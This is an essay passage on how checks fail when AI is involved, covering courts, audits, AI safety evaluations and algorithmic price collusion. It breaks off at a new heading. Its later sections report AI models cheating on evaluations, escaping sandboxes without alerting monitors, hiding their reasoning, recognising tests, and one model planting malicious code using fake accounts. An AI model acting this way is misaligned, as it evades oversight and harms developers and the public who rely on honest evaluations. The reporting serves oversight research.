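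The extra filings leave courts less time to check each one. By the second quarter of 2025, the number of documents and orders per court from the first 180 days of self-represented cases had risen by 158%. A court that spent the same total time on those cases as before would have about 39% as much time for each document or order. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes a Minnesota man who lost with a handwritten complaint and returned with a typed one, drafted with ChatGPT and Claude, and 50 further filings. Judge Patrick Schiltz, who dismissed that case too, called the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts".

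Better-looking complaints have not won more cases. Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed about 60% of resolved self-represented cases before AI and 63% after, while outright wins stayed below 1%. *The New Pro Se* (2026), from the University of Miami's Law & AI Lab, classed 13.9% of complaints not written on a standard form as AI-drafted and found that these were dismissed more often and earlier. The two results are compatible because if judges dismissed AI-drafted complaints 10 percentage points more often, and these made up 14% of the total, the overall dismissal rate would rise by only 1.4 points. The AI-drafted complaints also cited more authorities, which gives courts more to verify in cases they will probably dismiss.

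### The opponent's answer

A Georgia divorce case shows how a party with an opposing interest can catch errors that a judge misses. The husband's lawyer drafted an order containing bogus citations, and the trial court signed it. The wife pointed this out on appeal, and in 2025 the appeals court threw the order out. More such cases are likely because busy judges often ask lawyers for draft orders, according to an expert quoted in Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*.

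The opponent may be too overworked to check for errors, or may never appear. A California appeal court has appointed a judge to investigate prosecutors' AI errors in four Nevada County criminal cases (Johnson, 2026, *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*). A defendant in such a case depends on a defence lawyer with time to read the authorities the prosecution cites.

In a default judgment, the defendant never answers the claim and the court decides on the claimant's papers alone. US courts review millions of these a year. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have produced a smaller award, and 32% needed amendment before judgment.

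AI can partly make up for an absent opponent. Reviewers with an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents made up to 62% fewer errors and took up to 34% less time, with the largest gains on requirements that meant searching through many documents. The citations let a person check the assistant's answers against the documents. They are less helpful for finding defects the assistant missed, and if the creditor used the same model to draft its claim, the assistant may miss the same defects that the model missed in drafting.

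### The clerk's research and the judge's order

The best measurement of AI use by judges is a December 2025 survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The survey went to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 US federal judges in the courts studied, and 112 replied. About 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Research was the most common purpose, at 30.0%. Only 1.8% used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and the same share used it to "make decisions".

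These figures may be too low. The 1.8% represents only two judges, and the true share could be as high as about 6% from sampling error alone. Fifteen judges reported using specific AI tools but then said they did not use AI in their work, perhaps because they rarely use the tools or don't think of a research database as AI. Some judges did not know what their staff used. Judges who avoid AI may also have been more or less willing to reply than others, and the survey is a year old.

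The survey also makes it plausible that judges and lawyers share a research tool, as in the example. The most popular tool was the AI research service in Westlaw, a legal database that many law firms also use, and 38.4% of judges used it at least occasionally. If lawyers use the same service and it misreads a precedent, the error can reach both sides and the judge. Jaitley and colleagues did not survey lawyers, so the size of the overlap is unknown.

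An anecdote from the survey suggests that clerks can remain an independent check by doing their own work before consulting AI. One clerk finished a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI system to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI's memo were fake. The clerk had a finished memo to compare it with, whereas someone who starts from the AI's version has to overcome automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny.

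AI errors have already reached signed rulings. Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley found two federal judges who had approved inaccurate orders their staff drafted with AI. One of the orders came in a shareholders' fraud suit against a drug company, much like the investors' case. Both judges withdrew their orders after lawyers noticed errors that the staff and the judges had failed to catch.

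### Invented and misread precedents

Invented citations are the most conspicuous AI error in court and one of the easiest to catch. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gives an estimate of 712 decisions worldwide that discuss invented content, about 90% of them from 2025. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports at least 1,000 documented incidents of lawyers submitting fabricated citations by April 2026. Neither figure includes invented precedents that went unnoticed.

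Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes five errors:

- The cited case does not exist.
- The citation leads to a different case from the one named.
- The page number is wrong.
- The quotation is not exact.
- A real case, correctly cited, does not support the point.

A database lookup can find the first two kinds of error. Finding the others requires the text of the judgment, and finding the last also requires someone to understand it. The wrong deadline in the investors' case is an error of the last kind. The precedent exists and the page is right, so the citation would pass every automatic lookup.

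Lookups are still worthwhile because they take little effort and would have caught the Georgia citations. But as they remove invented cases, misread ones will make up a larger share of the remaining errors. A court could ask an AI system to compare each citation with the judgment it comes from. If that system misreads the judgment in the same way as the research tool, it will approve the mistake, and the court may become more confident in it.

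### The appeal

An appeal court decides questions of law afresh, with its own judges and clerks, so it should be the strongest of the five checks. But it reviews only cases that someone appeals, and investors who believe the deadline has passed have little reason to pay for an appeal. The trial court and the appeal court may also use the same vendor's AI.

If nobody appeals, the error can become harder to find. The trial judge publishes a ruling that the two years run from the announcement. The research tool adds the ruling to its database, and the next lawyer who asks about the deadline finds two cases that appear to agree. The new ruling adds no independent evidence, because it resulted from the tool's misreading of the earlier case. A careful reader must now work out why a genuine ruling conflicts with the precedent it cites.

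Appeal courts also depend on the trial judge's written reasons. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the law professor Eric Posner argued that AI systems give plausible legal reasons that may not explain how they reached their decisions. If so, an appeal court that corrects the stated reasons may not change how the system decides the next case. Posner's experiments suggest that human judges have the same problem.

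### Stricter than the judges

Experiments by Posner and Shivam Saran bear on what courts would lose if AI replaced judges. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that other researchers had put to 61 US federal judges. A driver had injured a passenger, whose pain, disfigurement and similar losses came to $750,000. Kansas law capped damages for such losses at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied.

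Half the judges sat in an imaginary Wyoming court, where the fixed rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The others sat in one in South Dakota, where a looser standard calls for the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The experiment's designers took this to be the state where both people lived. They also varied which of the two people deserved more sympathy. GPT-5 reached the designers' answer in all 200 runs, and the judges reached it 52% of the time. The table shows the judges' rate in each version.

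| Court | Correct result | Sympathetic passenger | Sympathetic driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wyoming (rule) | Cap applies | 33% | 100% |
| Wyoming (rule) | No cap | 100% | 75% |
| South Dakota (standard) | Cap applies | 18% | 33% |
| South Dakota (standard) | No cap | 54% | 75% |

The results may overstate how much more reliably the AI follows the law than judges do. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota cases have only one right answer, since the standard lets a judge weigh several connections. In Wyoming, where the answer is clear, the judges averaged 77% across the four versions, so the gap there is 23 percentage points instead of 48. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

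On the opposite reading, the judges were correcting an unjust law. They applied the cap in 31% of cases when the designers' answer required it in 46%, and they departed from that answer more under the flexible standard than under the rule. Sympathy for one side had no statistically significant effect overall, so the judges seem to have objected to the cap itself. Their view has some support, because they took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the real cap as unconstitutional. GPT-5 judges would have kept applying the cap until someone changed the law.

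Still, a court that strikes down a cap gives reasons that others can challenge, unlike a judge who quietly picks the other state's law. The experiment allowed only the second approach, so it doesn't show whether an AI judge would openly overturn an unjust rule if the law gave it the power.

Human judges seem less reliable as a check on AI in the earlier study. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, an appeal from a war-crimes conviction that 31 federal judges had already heard in an experiment. In one version, the defendant had expressed regret and worked for reconciliation. In the other, the defendant had mocked the tribunal. When precedent supported the conviction, the judges upheld it in only 40% of the cases with the sympathetic defendant, whereas GPT-4o upheld it every time. The model behaved much like law students who had heard the same case. Telling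 it to consider sympathy did not make it more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant.

None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. An appeal court can't review a motive that nobody states, and it might not approve of sympathy as a motive. The remorseful defendant was a Croat and the defiant one a Serb, so the experiment cannot separate mercy from a preference for one nationality. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were so few judges.

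Posner and Saran also tried other models in the damages case. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, while GPT-4.1 was right half the time, about as often as the judges. But GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, apparently because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived. If Wyoming's trial and appeal courts had both used it, appeals would not have corrected the error. The human judges disagreed with one another, which is unfair to individual litigants but gives an appeal court conflicting decisions to resolve.

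The evidence supports using the strongest models to check whether a draft ruling follows a clear rule, since judges made avoidable mistakes in applying such rules. It gives less support for letting these models decide cases that depend on a flexible standard. In close cases, Posner wants a human "to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

### Debate before a weaker judge

AI researchers have borrowed the courtroom's adversarial method to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, with a reward for the winner. They expected that lying in such a debate would be harder than exposing a lie.

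Suppose the company's AI presents an argument of 1,000 steps for dismissing the investors' suit. The judge cannot check all of it but can check any single step. The investors' AI accepts the starting point and rejects the conclusion, so it must dispute some step in between. The judge asks the investors' AI whether it accepts everything up to step 500. If it does, the disputed step is in the second half, and if not, in the first. Ten questions that each halve the remaining steps are enough to find the disputed one, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If that step is, for example, "the precedent counts from the announcement", the judge can settle it by reading one passage.

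The honest debater should win if the judge can decide the last step of the debate correctly, the debaters are about equally able and see the same evidence, and each wants to beat the other. The honest debater must also be able to locate the flaw in the other side's argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that, in trials with human debaters, a dishonest debater could build an argument so tangled that the honest one knew it was wrong but could not say where.

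Debate fails more simply when both AI systems make the same error. If both wrongly treat the two years as running from the announcement, neither disputes it and the judge never hears about the point. Giving two copies of one model opposite goals removes a shared motive, but it doesn't supply information that both copies lack.

The best-known experiments on AI debate date from 2024 and used models that are now old. Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. AI judges answered 76% correctly after a debate and 48% without one; human judges answered 88% and 60% correctly. Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who might be arguing for the right or the wrong answer. Debate also improved on judges' unaided answers when the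 debaters had text the judges lacked, but the results were mixed in mathematics, coding and logic.

A dispute over a precedent that the judge has not read resembles the tasks on which debate worked best. But Khan's judges used software that marked which of the debaters' quotations really came from the story. A court has a similar advantage only if it can check the precedent without relying on either side's tools.

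Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated in 2025 that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game if the supervised system was 400 points stronger than its overseer on the Elo scale used in chess. The same gap would give the stronger chess player an expected score of about 91%. That year, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which an honest system can win without needing far more computing power than a dishonest one, even against tangled arguments. Their proof assumes that small errors in judging individual steps do not change the final answer much. Legal arguments often violate that assumption because a single date can decide a case.

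Real litigation also lacks the equality between the two sides that the theory requires. A company can pay for the strongest model and lawyers to direct it, while a tenant facing eviction may have only a free chatbot. AI can narrow the gap between people with lawyers and people without, but when the two sides use unequal systems, the side that argues better may win even if its case is weaker.

### Rules by and for judges

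The rules so far deal mainly with the errors that are easiest to detect. Illinois's highest court allows AI as long as its use complies with existing legal and ethical standards. A few months after the policy took effect, a judge who had helped prepare it looked up a case cited in a filing and found that it did not exist, according to Route Fifty's *As AI-generated fake content mars legal cases, states want guardrails* (2026). In 2023, Quebec's Superior Court asked litigants to take authorities only from reliable sources, such as court websites and established legal publishers, and to have a person verify anything AI produced. Following that guidance would prevent most invented cases, but it would stop the wrong deadline only if the person read the precedent closely enough.

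Some courts require lawyers to label text they produced with AI. In Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), the legal journalist Joe Patrice said these rules will soon be useless, because AI is entering almost all legal software and every document would carry the label. Disclosing how someone used AI may be more informative than a label. A Connecticut magistrate judge ordered a party to hand over the prompts its expert had given an AI system, reasoning that they were part of the expert's method. The order is on hold while the party objects, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.

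Judges face fewer rules than the lawyers who appear before them. In the federal survey, a third of judges permitted or encouraged AI in their chambers, 20.4% formally prohibited it, and 24.1% had no official policy. A New York bill, S.10741, would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly include or rely on fabricated legal authority, but using AI would not in itself be misconduct. The state's judicial conduct commission would have to consider how many authorities were fake, whether they affected the result, and what the judge had done to verify them.

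The bill would give judges a personal reason to look up citations, and an AI clerk has no such reason. But it exempts errors that come solely from good-faith interpretation, and a judge who trusted the tool's account of a real precedent would probably qualify. The exemption is sensible, since judges who risked punishment for every misreading would be less independent, but it also means that discipline will not catch the wrong deadline.

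Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the federal judiciary's effort to write AI rules has stalled over the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Officials are moving towards shelving the effort. One draft rule, published for comment in August 2025, would have held machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the reliability standard for expert witnesses. The draft concerned evidence, so it would not have covered a judge's own research.

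Shah and Levy suggest that AI could help courts keep up with the extra cases, and raise the idea of a new lower tier of courts that would handle the simplest ones mostly with AI. People often have no lawyer in those cases, so courts would rely on AI most where an opponent is least likely to catch its errors.

A court could compensate for a missing opponent by requiring a clerk to read, outside the research tool, every precedent that decides a case. If clerks did this 90% of the time, the wrong deadline would go undetected in 5% of cases where investors have no lawyer (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8), instead of 41%. An alert lawyer would give the same protection. However, the growth in filings is reducing the time clerks have for this reading.

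## Audits and safety evaluations carried out by AI

An audit, unlike a court case, has no party that would look for errors because it stands to lose from them. The audited organisation supplies the evidence, and the auditor tests it against a standard and certifies the result to outsiders who never see the evidence. Their trust depends on the auditor having no stake in the result. An AI company can have both its accounts and its models audited.

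### Financial audits

A financial auditor works out where errors are most likely, gathers evidence about those areas from contracts, invoices and bank records, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow accounting standards. Audit firms now use AI in the first two steps. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes growing use of automated tools for both steps at the six largest firms. PwC and Deloitte are adopting AI agents for tasks such as analysing financial statements, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026). In the United States, staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found in 2024 that firms used generative AI mostly for research and administration, such as drafting memos, and rarely to test the accounts.

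Nobody has published good figures on whether the tools improve audits. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that none of the six firms in the FRC's review formally monitored the tools' effect on audit quality.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), the first from any audit regulator, tells firms how to reduce the risks. Vendors rarely share their training data, so firms usually can't inspect what a model learned and may have to test its answers more thoroughly. The FRC also suggests having one LLM review another's work, and considers a review by the same model meaningful if it gets different instructions. A review by the same model can catch random errors, but probably not a rule the model has learned wrongly. Another vendor's model may also get the same rule wrong.

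In one of the FRC's examples, a firm asks an AI tool to assess a company's internal controls one at a time and then combine the results, but doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses that the controls share. The tool may then overrate the controls as a whole. Anyone who assesses an auditor, a court and a regulator separately can make the same mistake.

In another example, an AI tool summarises a client's board minutes and cites the passage behind each point. The imaginary firm still requires an auditor to read the minutes. It considered a more complex system that might justify a lighter review, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough.

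American regulators have been slower. Christina Ho, then a PCAOB board member, said in November 2025 that the board had fallen behind and that firms needed guidance on validating models (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025)). A month later, its acting chair, George Botic, said that AI was already improving parts of the audit but could erode core qualities of an effective auditor (The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Officials Flag Opportunities and Risks as AI and Private Equity Expand*). The board's recent amendments on technology-assisted analysis do not specifically address AI, according to the accountants' association CalCPA. By May 2026, dozens of comment letters were urging the PCAOB to put AI near the top of its agenda.

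### One model for the auditor and the client

Regulators wrote the rules on auditor independence with people, money and contracts in mind. The US Securities and Exchange Commission bars auditors from investing in a client, keeping its books or, in general, designing its financial systems. The last two bans are meant to stop auditors from checking their own work.

These rules apply oddly to AI. Suppose a company uses an AI tool to decide which of its contracts contain leases that belong in the accounts. If its audit firm built the tool, the firm would probably lose its independence. If the company and the firm both use the same model from an outside vendor, the specific bans don't apply, even though the model would be checking its own work. A firm can even use a model from an AI company it audits, if it buys on ordinary customer terms. Developing a product jointly with that company would put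 the firm's independence at greater risk.

The Commission also asks whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. A regulator could stretch this test to cover an auditor and client that use the same model, but it fits poorly because an impartial auditor can still share the client's error. A rule about evidence would be more direct, and could require auditors to record which model prepared the client's figures and to check the important ones by some other means.

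### Testing AI models

In a safety evaluation, the developer supplies the model and its records. Evaluators set the model tasks, grade its answers, search the transcripts for bad behaviour and report on the risk. They have no equivalent of the accounting standards that let an auditor point to the rule a company broke, so they often have to argue about what the rule should be. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Good scores may mean only that training taught the model to game the tests.

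AI now does part of the work of writing tests and grading the answers. In the best-known result on writing tests, from 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had models write 154 sets of test questions. Human reviewers agreed with 90–100% of the answers the models had marked as correct. On grading, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4's choice between two chatbot answers matched people's choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But they measured which answer people preferred, which is little evidence of whether a grader would notice a dangerous one.

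Searching for hidden faults was harder. In 2025 Anthropic had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had trained to have a concealed flaw. A single investigation found the flaw 13% of the time, and pooling many investigations raised the rate to 42%. Models have improved greatly since these three experiments, so the figures are more useful for comparing how hard the tasks were than for estimating current success rates.

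The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, uses an AI monitor to find cases where models cheat in its evaluations. Staff estimated how many cases the monitor missed by comparing its results with cases they had found by hand, and AISI treats the monitor's counts as minimums. In one case, a faulty setup had made a cybersecurity task impossible, and the model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert.

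### Monitors that see less

Developers also use AI to monitor other AI systems as they work. Typically, one leading model reviews another's actions and the reasoning it writes down while planning them (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). AISI's December report found that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had anticipated in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

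Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. With no written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use.

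AISI then told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, sealed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reports the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. However, it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

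An auditor who relied on such a monitor's log could therefore find a clean record for two quite different reasons.

### Models that suspect a test

A company knows when its auditors are coming, but most of its records date from before the visit, whereas a model produces its evidence during the test. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

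A model can consider that it may be in a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic tried to measure the effect on behaviour with an automated audit, in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity and an AI judge scored the results. The judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did little to estimate how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the good results.

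Bad evaluation results need less discounting than good ones. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's developer. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

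Newer Claude models attacked less. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Transcripts of ordinary use could help settle the question, since a model has less reason to suspect a test there, but Anthropic holds them.

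### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers' reports about themselves can rely on AI judgement too. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate. If those models overrate work like their own, the figure is too high, and an outsider would need the underlying records to check.

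METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got unusually good access to such records. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, holding about fifteen interviews with employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)).

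The access also let METR compare what Anthropic published with what the company knew. In its public risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

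Anthropic controls METR's access. In October it announced that six METR staff had company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can redact non-public information, and METR may disclose that Anthropic has done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers advance faster. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

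Readers of a financial audit, like readers of METR's AI evaluations, don't see the underlying evidence. But the PCAOB, the US regulator of public company auditors, inspects auditors' working papers, and no regulator does this for METR.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would fail the standard for accountants because its staff have social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The comparison with accountants partly favours METR, which took no payment from Anthropic, whereas companies pay their financial auditors. Gyges is more convincing on authority, because a listed company that dismisses its auditor must disclose the dismissal and appoint another, while Anthropic's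 commitment to METR is voluntary.

METR accepted free use of Anthropic's AI, mostly for data analysis, so even this outside check relied partly on the audited company's product. METR is also one of the evaluators at both companies, so a flaw in its methods could affect the assessments of each.

### Reading everything, or reading independently

Auditors traditionally test a sample because people cannot read every record. Suppose a company has 10,000 contracts, and its AI has overlooked a lease in 50 of them. An auditor who reads 100 contracts at random has a 39% chance of reading at least one of the 50. An AI that reads all 10,000 would match that even if it had only a 1% chance of recognising each overlooked lease, provided those chances were independent. If it had a 40% chance of recognising each one, it would find about 20.

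The AI's errors may not be independent. If 50 contracts contain the same unusual clause, and the auditor uses the same model that misread it for the company, the AI will miss all 50 even though it reads every contract. The report would still state that the firm had examined every contract, and investors might trust it more than a report based on a sample of 100. The FRC warns of a milder form of this problem, that a procedure covering every item may give less conclusive evidence about each one. The remedy is to also have a person who hasn't seen the AI's reasoning read a random sample of the contracts it passed.

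A review in which AI reads every transcript it is given can also miss incidents if some transcripts are left out. In July 2026, Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had got into real outside systems. The agents found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff discovered the missing set in August while assembling files for METR.

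Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The two stages found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. No team of people could have read that much. But finding four known cases is a weak test of the method, since a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Preparing records for METR, the outside evaluator, had made Anthropic's staff notice which ones were missing, something more reading of the original files could not have revealed.

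## Competition and trading between AI systems

An auditor has to look for faults, but a competing seller checks its rivals' prices just by trying to make money. If one petrol station charges too much, another can win its customers by charging slightly less, and nobody has to know what a fair price would be. This works only while the rival expects to gain more from those customers than it would lose from the response. When every seller expects a price cut to start a price war, they may all keep prices high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. Each seller then resembles a lenient auditor with a shared motive, because it can see the overcharge and profits from leaving it alone.

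### When undercutting stops paying

Suppose several sellers are charging a high price, and each earns a profit of π_C per period. One of them could undercut the others and earn a larger profit, π_D, for one period. The others would then cut their own prices for good, leaving every seller with the competitive profit, π_N. Whether undercutting is profitable overall depends on the discount factor, δ, the value today of one dollar of profit in the next period. δ is below 1 because people prefer money sooner and the market may change in the meantime.

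Keeping the price high is worth π_C / (1 − δ) in total. Undercutting is worth π_D + δ · π_N / (1 − δ). The first is at least as large as the second when

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / (π_D − π_N)

Two stations that sell identical petrol might together earn $1,000 a day at the monopoly price, the price that maximises their joint profit. If they share the customers equally, each earns $500. A station that undercuts by a cent earns almost $1,000 for a day, and after that competition drives both profits to zero. Keeping the price high is worthwhile only if a station values a dollar of tomorrow's profit at 50 cents or more today, a threshold given by (1,000 − 500) / (1,000 − 0) = 0.5. With five stations, each earns only $200 at the monopoly price, so the threshold rises to 0.8. For n identical sellers it is 1 − 1/n, which is why economists expect tacit collusion to be harder in markets with more sellers.

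High prices are also easier to sustain when rivals respond quickly to a cut. If the others need L periods to respond, the undercutter keeps the extra profit for L periods, and δ in the condition becomes δ to the power L. Two stations with a weekly discount factor of 0.9 can keep prices high if they notice a cut within a week. If they take seven weeks, undercutting is profitable, because 0.9⁷ is 0.48, just under the threshold of 0.5. Software that reads a rival's price every few minutes removes this delay.

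High prices can last when this condition holds, but sellers who cannot talk to one another must still arrive at a high price and work out how the others will respond to a cut, which is difficult for people.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple pricing programs can learn to collude by trial and error. They put two programs in a simulated market where each sold a slightly different product, so a small price cut won only some of the rival's customers. Each product cost 1.00 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92.

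The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each kept a table with an entry for every combination of the two prices in the last period and its own possible next price. With 15 possible prices, that made 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375 entries, each an estimate of future profit. After every period, the program updated the entry it had just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (profit this period + δ · best estimate for the next period)

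The learning rate, α, sets how much weight the newest experience gets. In the main example, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. If the old estimate is 5.00, the profit is 0.30 and the best estimate for the next period is 5.20, the new experience is worth 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.24, and the estimate rises to 5.00 + 0.15 × (5.24 − 5.00) = 5.036. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually switched to the prices with the highest estimates. Nobody told them to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

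Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with an index that most later studies have adopted:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit measure is 0 under full competition and 1 when the sellers together earn as much as a monopolist who owned them all. The programs reached 0.70 to 0.90, depending on how they learned.

To find out what kept prices high, the experimenters forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically dropped to about 1.54 next, and prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it, typically by 3–4%. When the experimenters lowered δ to 0.35, below the threshold of about 0.4 for punishment to work in this market, the index fell to 0.16, and most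 of that could come from the coarse list of allowed prices. The programs therefore colluded only when punishment could work.

The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common between two sellers, rare among three and almost unknown among four. In some later experiments, though, people did about as well as the programs.

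The main weakness is that the programs learn slowly. In one typical setting they needed 850,000 periods to settle, which is eight years if a period lasts five minutes. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the programs had learned to coordinate with one particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had not trained together, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

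### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which gained access to AI pricing software around 2017. Because stations do not announce that they have adopted it, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices, such as how often it changed them and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

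Stations that adopted the software might have raised their margins anyway, for instance because they were better run. To allow for this, the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in their summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, that adoption raised margins by about 15%. The effect was much stronger for stations with local rivals, which suggests that the software did more than forecast demand well. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all had adopted than where none had. In an earlier version, restricted to markets with two stations, Assad estimated the increase at 28% and found no change when only one of the two had adopted.

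After adoption, stations in these markets were more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This pattern fits punishment, but it also fits ordinary competition, since customers would want a station to match every cut immediately. The high margins make punishment more plausible, but the study relied on inferred adoption and had no data on which program each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that one vendor, a2i Systems, had many customers in Germany. If rival stations used the same product, the high margins might have come from shared control of prices instead of two programs learning not to undercut each other.

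### Language models as pricing managers

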